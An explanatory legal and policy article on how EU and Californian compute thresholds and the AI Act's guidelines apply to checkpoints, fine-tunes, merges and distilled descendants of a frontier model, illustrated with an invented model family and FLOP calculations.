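# Regulatory status of checkpoints, fine-tunes and distilled descendants of a threshold-crossing AI model

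## Checkpoints, fine-tunes, distilled models and regulatory thresholds

Some governments place extra duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The duties above these thresholds include safety evaluations and incident reports (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Many AI companies also have their own safety policies, which call for stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability.

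A rule of this kind usually describes one model, but a developer rarely has just one. A large training run produces a series of saved copies. The developer turns some of them into products of several sizes, and partners and third parties build further models from these. The legal wording mostly determines which of these models the duties apply to, but it is hard to follow without knowing what each model consists of.

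### What a training run leaves behind

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed layout of its calculations, and parameters or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They define a model in much the same way, as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface and other components. On that definition, changing the weights changes the model, while adding a content filter changes only the system.

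Training begins with random weights. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token. Large runs last weeks or months and hardware fails, so developers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that anyone with the file can run. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its checkpoints, saves one at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 for a single model. The spacing varies widely between models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives intervals of roughly 4 billion tokens for the released checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B and 210 billion for those of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model.

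*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses working definitions that divide the training run into three successive phases: pretraining on a massive and varied body of text, a shorter midtraining phase that mixes in more specialised material such as code and mathematics, and post-training on a much smaller dataset. The model before post-training is the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

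Two related models can share almost all their pretraining and still differ widely in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting unseen text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models.

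A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is probably weaker than its compute figure suggests. Developers usually shrink the size of the weight adjustments towards the end of a run, and the model's performance settles and improves during this decay phase. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens and kept the last 5 trillion for the decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that before the decay, an average of several recent checkpoints beat the single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks, and that most of this gap closed during the decay. *EvoLM* (2025) compared small models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same counts from a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints did consistently worse. Some of that weakness takes little compute to repair, though, since whoever holds the file can run a short decay phase.

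It is also not always obvious which checkpoint is "the model". *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers selected the checkpoint at iteration 1,056,000, although they had later ones, up to 1,067,920. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, A.X K2, whose developers averaged the last six checkpoints, giving more weight to the recent ones. They released the average as the base model, so the released weights did not exist at any point during the training run.

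### How each kind of relative is made

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, usually on much less data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning uses the same underlying operations as pretraining but typically takes less than 1% of the compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A fine-tune has all the parent model's weights, most of them slightly changed. Fine-tunes are numerous because they take so little compute to make. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

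Training an adapter takes even fewer resources. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra numbers to use alongside them. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while a B and an A of rank 16 together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter file contains none of the parent's weights and is useless without them. Once a user adds BA to W, the result is an ordinary fine-tune.

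A quantised copy keeps all of the parent model's weights but rounds them to lower precision. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits and cut that to 8 or 4 to make the model cheaper to run. At 4 bits, a model with 300 billion parameters shrinks from about 600 gigabytes to about 150. Quantisation does not require new training.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging the corresponding weights. *WSM* (2025) distinguishes merging independently trained models to pool their skills from averaging checkpoints of a single training run to smooth out noise. A.X K2 is an example of the second use. Each parent contributes to the merged weights, but no parent's weights are kept unchanged.

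Developers can also grow a model by copying a smaller model's weights into part of a larger one and training the whole. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a family of models grown this way from 2 billion parameters to 5 billion, 9 billion and then 120 billion, with each stage starting from a checkpoint of the previous one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that growing a model saves 20 to 76% of compute, depending on the method.

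Distillation, unlike saving a checkpoint or fine-tuning, can transfer a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. With full access to the teacher, the student can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. With access only to the teacher's text, for which a customer account is enough, the developer collects a large number of answers and uses them as training data. Either way, the student has its own weights, often in a different architecture. In a hybrid method, the developer starts the student from a slimmed-down copy of the teacher, so the student does contain some of the teacher's weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation decouples what a deployed model can do from the original training run. Pistillo and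 Villalobos collect early examples, including MiniMA, distilled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and Orca, which a team of six trained on outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a dangerous ability passes to a student.

A model's descendants are all the models made from it by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Lineage is which model came from which, or the record of it. It is easy to get wrong even when every file is public. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned version of InternLM2, a Chinese model, was made from internlm2-base-7b, not from the similarly named internlm2-7b, which had received additional pretraining.

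### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal line set by the amount of computation that went into training. It rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute perform better. Pistillo and Villalobos call such lines simple and clean, "albeit imprecise". For a language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

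The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. The model multiplies by each weight once and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Working backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error takes about 4 more. Generating text with a finished model requires only the first step, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. In sparse models, where each token passes through only some of the weights, only those weights count.

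A capability threshold is based on what tests or expert judgement show a model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. It is closer to what regulators worry about but much harder to apply, because someone has to think of the danger, design a test for it and run the test competently.

Compute has recently become a less reliable proxy for capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues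 that compute thresholds remain a useful pre-screen at the training stage but do not amount to a regime for what happens to a model afterwards. Most of what happens afterwards is the creation of related models, such as fine-tunes and distilled models.

### Crossing and recognition

Crossing is the moment a model passes a threshold, and recognition is the moment its developer or a regulator knows that it has or will. When the threshold is set in compute, the two can coincide, or recognition can come first. According to a recital of the EU's AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

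When a model crosses a capability threshold, people nearly always recognize it later, sometimes months later. Tests take time, many make sense only after post-training is over, and the relevant test may not exist yet. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities as pretraining improves and says "we may not be testing for them today".

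The date on which a model crosses a threshold can be unclear. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can substitute for about 100 times the training compute. An unchanged model may therefore test below a threshold in spring and above it in autumn, when testers let it work for longer. A developer who dates the crossing to the end of training is making an assumption, though usually a sensible one.

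### An invented model family

The following model family is invented, with figures chosen to fall close to the real thresholds. Its central model, M, has 300 billion parameters, all active for every token, and trains on 60 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | What it is | Training compute (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
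| C | Checkpoint of M's run at 50 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^25 | Goes to a partner on 1 March |
| M | The finished model | 1.08 × 10^26 | Training ends on 1 May |
| P | The partner's fine-tune of C | 2 × 10^24, on top of C's 9.0 × 10^25 | Release in June |
| S | The developer's own student of M, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Release in June |
| O | An outsider's student, trained on outputs of M that the outsider bought | Left open | Left open |

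On 1 August, tests show that M has a dangerous capability.

M's run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through. It passes 10^26 only at about 55.6 trillion, after C has left the developer. C is therefore above the European threshold and a tenth short of the Californian one. The partner's fine-tuning adds about 2% to C's compute, equivalent to some 1.1 trillion tokens, and brings P's total to 9.2 × 10^25, still below the Californian threshold. Strictly speaking, P descends from C, an earlier checkpoint of M, rather than from M itself, and its training did not include the last 10 trillion tokens of M's run.

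Training S took less than a hundredth of M's compute. But M also generated 10 trillion tokens for S's training, of which the developer kept 1 trillion. Generating them took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the compute used to train S, so S's total depends heavily on whether the generation counts. Pistillo and Villalobos anticipated a more extreme case, in which a developer never releases the teacher and sells only a student that is below the threshold. They proposed either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. The first proposal would cover S. The second would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which S exceeds only if the generation counts.

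The test results that arrive on 1 August cover only M. By then, P and S have been in public use for weeks and the partner has had C for five months, but nobody has yet tested P, S or C for the same capability.

Any rule that might apply to this family has to settle four questions:

1. Which relatives are covered? C and P contain weights from M's run; S and O contain none.
2. Who owes the duty? M's developer made S and handed over C, but the partner made P and the outsider made O, and either may know little about how M came to be.
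3. From what date? The compute crossing, the handover of C, the end of training, the June releases and the August tests all have some claim.
4. On what proof? Compute figures are self-reported, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or the UK for checking them or for detecting distillation that gets round a threshold. File comparison helps only with exact copies. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, to match Ai2's released OLMo 2 13B Instruct to the checkpoint at step 360, but one round of fine-tuning or quantisation would have changed the hash, and a student like O has no file in common with its teacher to compare.

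## The European Union: a developer's own checkpoints and smaller versions

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is also classed as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. M, at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, clearly belongs to that class. How the Act applies to C and S depends on whether each counts as the same model as M or as a separate one, and the Act has no rule for deciding that.

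The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill much of the gap. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, ask for a recall in serious cases, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

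The official web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the only publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Its description matches the July 2025 text, so both 2026 dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a newer version.

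### One pre-training run, one model

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to define the boundaries of a model, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which a footnote describes as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Small experimental runs may come before it. Anything developed downstream of that run by the provider, or by someone else on its behalf, is still the same model, whether it is developed before or after release.

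C and M are therefore one model at two stages. That model also includes a 4-bit copy of M, an average of M's last six checkpoints, and a version that the developer fine-tunes for programming and sells under a different name.

For now, the European Commission treats every version that descends from one provider's pre-training run as one model, for the sake of legal certainty. It explains on the AI Act Service Desk, its website for companies' questions, that it does not yet see a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that do not. Developers constantly make small changes to models already on sale, and sometimes they do much more post-training and market the result as a new model. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release is legally a new model, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

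The Commission had considered a narrower rule in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working paper from April of that year. Under that rule, a provider's own modification could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute at the relevant threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. If M's developer had spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the draft would have presumed the result to be a distinct model with its own risk assessment. Under the final text, the result is still M. Another option would be to classify modified models by how their behaviour changes, which Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked on in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre.

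The final rule is easier to apply than either alternative, and it stops a developer from avoiding duties by renaming a version. Its weakness is that versions with very different abilities can now count as one legal model, since so much of a model's ability comes from post-training. The Commission addresses this by requiring the provider to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. An assessment of M as it stood in May would not be enough for a much stronger version in November.

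### What goes into the compute count

An annex to the guidelines explains how to add up the "cumulative" training compute that the Act compares with 10^25 FLOP. In general, providers should include all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The more specific rules matter most for distilled and merged models.

| Use of compute | In the count? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
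| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the weights that go into a merge, or that a new model starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and exploratory research | No |

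The Commission illustrates the rule on discarded samples with a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. By the same rule, all 10 trillion tokens that M generated for S count. The guidelines have no formula for generating text, so the usual estimate has to serve:

generation: 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

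training of S: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

total: about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP

S is thus a third below the European threshold. If only the trillion tokens that the developer kept had counted, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10^24, a fifth as much. S would have crossed the threshold if M had generated more than about 15.5 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion, the total would have been 1.27 × 10^25.

Other ways of making a model the size of S give very different totals:

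| How the developer makes S | Compute besides S's own training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M generates 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | No |
| M generates 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| M computes its next-token probabilities for all 15 trillion of S's training tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, barely |
| S starts from a slimmed-down copy of M's weights | 1.08 × 10^26 | 1.09 × 10^26 | Yes |
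| The developer trains S on public synthetic data only | None | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |

The guidelines do not mention the third case, in which M generates no text and only supplies probabilities for S to match. The general rule seems to cover it, since M's calculations contribute to what S learns.

The fourth case is probably the easiest to confuse with ordinary distillation. The compute used to train M counts towards S if S takes over some of M's weights, but not if S learns only from M's outputs. The annex expressly lets providers leave out the compute used to train a distillation parent, and the European Commission repeats this on the Service Desk. A summary of the guidelines that adds the 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP used to train M to the count for S is therefore wrong, unless S contains weights from M. The April working paper already counted the compute behind inherited weights, but did not yet exclude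 the training of distillation parents.

Leaving out the parent's training compute has the odd effect that the count for S doesn't reflect how good a teacher M is. If the developer had trained M on ten times as much data and M had become a much better teacher, the count would be the same, because generating a token with M takes the same number of operations however long M was trained. The count depends on the teacher's size and how much text it produces.

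The exemption for public data is also open to abuse. The Commission justifies it because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a good reason when a developer collects text from the web, but a developer who publishes its own dataset knows how much compute it took to make. Read literally, the exemption might let M's developer publish the synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the count. The guidelines do not say whether the discarded samples would have to be public too.

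A merged model can cross the threshold without any new training. If a developer averages the weights of two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The annex does not discuss averaging several checkpoints from one run, but the sensible reading is that the shared part of the run counts once.

Finally, providers may use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider whose true total is 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith report 9.8 × 10^24. The threshold is therefore somewhat imprecise for a model like S, but the margin makes no difference for M, which is at nearly eleven times the threshold.

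### Whether S is part of M

The compute count matters only if S is a separate model. If S is part of M's lifecycle, it has systemic-risk status through M, however little compute went into it.

There is a fair case that it does. Paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, and the Commission chose its broad reading with those techniques in mind. In the annex, the Commission excludes the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That phrase makes sense only if a teacher and its student can sometimes be the same model.

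The argument for treating S as a new model is that it was trained from random weights on 15 trillion tokens, only one trillion of which came from M. That fits the footnote's description of a large pre-training run, and a new run starts a new lifecycle. At 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, S is also well above 10^23, the Commission's indicative level for a general-purpose model. In its April working paper, the AI Office treated a general-purpose model as distinct if the same company made it through another large pre-training run. The final guidelines omit that sentence but don't contradict it.

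On balance, S looks more like a new model, because paragraph 23 covers development downstream of a particular pre-training run and S had its own. The answer would change if the developer had started S from M's weights, or had given it only a short round of training on M's outputs. For cases in between, there is no test of how much a student must derive from its teacher to count as the same model, and a regulator worried about S could reasonably argue that the Commission named distillation deliberately.

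S is a new model with a count of 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so its provider has only the ordinary duties of documentation, copyright and transparency. The Act defines the systemic-risk class by capability, which it presumes from compute, but the European Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated their model. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers from the Commission, lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation.

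When the Commission designates a model on these grounds, the provider's extra duties begin only when it learns of the decision. If the Commission designated S in October because of what the August tests had shown about M, the developer would have owed no systemic-risk duties for S between June and October. By contrast, a provider that crosses the compute threshold and fails to notify has these duties from the date of the crossing.

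If S is instead part of M, the developer cannot easily remove it from the class. When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the argument has to cover the whole model, including M. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to declassify a model, because it regards them as a way of managing a risk that is still there.

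### Handing C to a partner

Before 1 March, C exists only inside the company. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A recital (one of the explanatory passages before the articles) is narrower, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release.

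The exemption is limited for a model above the threshold because, as the European Commission points out, some duties cover development. A provider has to document its training, and Article 55 requires it to assess risks that stem from development as well as from use. It also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the run starts. M's developer plans a run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, so its notification is due long before C exists.

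The handover to the partner then puts C on the market, even without a public release. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. Under paragraph 57 of its guidelines, a company that first makes its model available to a downstream company on the EU market is the provider and has to comply.

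Together with the lifecycle rule, this implies that the first supply of C is also the first supply of M, because they are the same model, although the guidelines do not state this explicitly. The developer has therefore placed M on the European market on 1 March, two months before it finishes training M, and needs M's documentation and risk assessment by 1 March. The later release of the finished M is a key decision within the lifecycle and calls for another thorough assessment, but it is not a new placing on the market.

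Whether giving C to the partner counts as commercial supply depends largely on what the partner does with it. If the partner tests or trains C on the developer's behalf, that work is part of the developer's own development. A purely scientific collaboration might also not count as commercial supply. Here, the partner fine-tunes C and releases P as its own product, so it is hard to describe the handover as anything but commercial. Separately, the fine-tuning may make the partner a provider, for which the Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the original model's compute.

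If the partner is outside the EU and brings an application built on the model to Europe, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point, and the original developer is still the provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems, the partner becomes the provider. One contract term can thus shift all the provider's duties to a company that played no part in the pre-training and may know little about the data.

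### Models that never leave the company

A developer might also keep M to itself and sell only S. Under the guidelines, a provider's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if something the provider supplies to others depends on that use, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. M generated some of the data used to train S, so there is a reasonable argument that selling S places M on the market. The developer would reply that M was only a development tool and that Article 2(8) exempts development. The guidelines do not address this case.

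The wider question of internal use is also unsettled. The recital's exemption for purely internal processes is immediately followed by a statement that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. In its earlier answers, the European Commission accordingly restricted the exemption to models without systemic risk. It is more guarded in its newer answer on the Service Desk, where it says that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least" where it is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights.

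*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, examines the arguments about whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The best textual argument against coverage is that the Act applies to AI systems a company puts into service, including for its own use, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A company that only uses its own model has arguably not placed it on the market.

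Pistillo's main answer again relies on the recital, which treats a provider's model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always do this before they use a model seriously, because model weights alone cannot run experiments or edit code. He adds that the opposite view would give a strange result, with the Act covering weak AI systems inside a company but not its strongest models.

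He also reads the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly. On his reading, a model is exempt only if research was the company's "sole purpose" both in building it and in starting to use it, so a general-purpose model that also helps with product development would hardly qualify. The argument from the recital is persuasive for a model that staff use every day, such as a coding assistant, but weaker for a checkpoint that researchers load once to measure its error, since nobody has put a system into service. In practice, therefore, most saved copies of M trigger no duties by themselves, although they belong to a model whose provider already has duties.

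### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act and the guidelines do not specify how often a developer should test a model during training. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, while other companies must show compliance by other means. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

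The Code's safety and security chapter requires a company to do a full risk assessment, at a minimum, before placing a model on the market. During the rest of the model's lifecycle, the company runs lighter evaluations at trigger points that it describes and justifies in advance. It can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model may use on each answer, or what tools the model can reach. The lighter evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company has to widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

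If M's developer sets a trigger point at every 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it tests M five times during the run, the fourth time at 8 × 10^25 (about 44 trillion tokens) and the fifth at 10^26. C, at 9 × 10^25, falls between these two, so nobody would routinely test the copy that the partner receives. But handing C over places it on the market, which requires the full assessment first. For the hundreds of checkpoints that stay in the company, the developer has only the test results of neighbouring checkpoints.

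The August result would probably start the process again. A signatory has to update its report on a model and repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. On the Commission's reading of "model", the new assessment would cover C as well as M.

The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another. The comparison is made risk by risk, so a model can qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. It needs a safe reference model, which has to satisfy three conditions:

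1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

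The newer model then has to satisfy three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the newer model could lead to the harm in question.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the newer model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the two, in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk, and there is no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

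The company must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The main benefit is that it need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. Separately, the Code waives its security requirements for any model that is less capable than some model whose weights can already be downloaded. An 8-billion-parameter model like S may well qualify.

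S would need the "similarly safe or safer" status only in the cases above where it has systemic-risk duties to reduce. It has none with 10 trillion generated tokens and a lifecycle of its own, but it does with 20 trillion, and M is then the obvious reference model. S would probably score lower than M on every benchmark. The third condition is harder to meet if the developer offers S for download, because users could then remove safeguards that they cannot change in M, which the developer runs on its own servers.

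The comparison also makes S's assessment depend on what the developer later learns about M. If the August tests show that M's biological risk is unacceptable, M is no longer a safe reference model for that risk. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for S or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

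## The European Union: models modified by someone else

Under the lifecycle rule, everything a provider develops from its own pre-training run is one model. The rule does not cover changes made by a downstream modifier, someone who is neither the provider nor acting for it. According to a recital of the AI Act, general-purpose models can be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when a modification produces a new model or when the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model.

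Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indicator of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### The one-third rule

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate it, they use a fallback figure instead: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The partner used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to turn C into P. Whether that much compute exceeds the limit depends on the starting model:

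| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third (FLOP) | Does 2 × 10^24 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, compute known | 9.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | Taken as 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| S, compute known | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Model without systemic risk, compute unknown | Taken as 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the weights counts here, so the compute M used to generate text for S does not count toward S's figure.

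The partner used about 2% of C's compute, a fifteenth of the indicator's threshold. The partner would also fall below the threshold if the original model were M, as one could argue because C and M are legally the same model. The threshold would then rise to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The fallback limit is one-ninth of the real limit for C, because it equals the lowest limit that any model above 10^25 FLOP could have. A partner that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the limit if it could not find out C's compute, but not if M's developer disclosed it. The fallback would also change if the systemic-risk threshold changed. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

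The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 37 times as much compute with C's 300 billion parameters as with S's 8 billion. A fixed limit would therefore catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so a modifier in effect exceeds the relative limit by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The partner trained C on about 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with the original 50 trillion. The same compute would have trained S on 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times its original 15 trillion.

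This reasoning supports a limit that rises with the number of parameters, but the Commission's limit also rises with the amount of original training data. A modifier of S reaches the limit after training on 5 trillion tokens, while a modifier of C reaches it only after 16.7 trillion. If the partner had trained C on another 10 trillion tokens, it would have used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than enough for a new model with systemic risk but still below the one-third limit.

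The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not settle whether successive modifications add up, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If the partner repeated its fine-tune of C, the sixteenth round would take the total past a third of C's compute, though each round counted separately would fall far below that level.

### Duties above the limit

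If the partner had spent 4 × 10^25 FLOP and become a provider, its ordinary duties would apply only to the modification. It could add to the existing technical documentation instead of writing its own, and its copyright policy and training-data summary would cover only the new data.

The safety duties are heavier. When someone becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model still has high-impact capabilities, which are the legal basis for the systemic-risk class. The partner would then have every duty of that class, beginning with notifying the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright and data duties to the modification, but they set no such limit on the risk assessment. A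 company probably could not assess the risks of a fine-tune without assessing the resulting model.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest article by compliance professionals, describes a timing problem for companies that modify older models. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that substantially modifies such a model in the meantime may have duties before the original provider does, and may need information that the original provider does not yet have to supply.

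All this applies only if the partner is the one modifying the model. That is less clear when a customer fine-tunes through an API, an online interface to a model on the developer's servers, because the customer supplies the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment in which control over the weights may be an important factor. If the partner had fine-tuned M through the developer's API, the developer might therefore count as the modifier, and the result would be another version of M. That would be sensible, since the developer could test the result and shut it down. But the partner has its own copy of C, so P is clearly the partner's modification.

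### Who answers for P

Under the one-third indicator, the partner is not P's provider, and no other role in the Act's rules for models would give it duties. The European Commission explains on its Service Desk that the rules for AI systems cover deployers, importers and distributors as well as providers, but the rules for general-purpose models cover only providers. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, notes that the provider of a system and the provider of the model inside it can be different companies, each with its own duties. If the partner builds P into a chatbot, it may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but that duty does not include testing P for dangerous capabilities.

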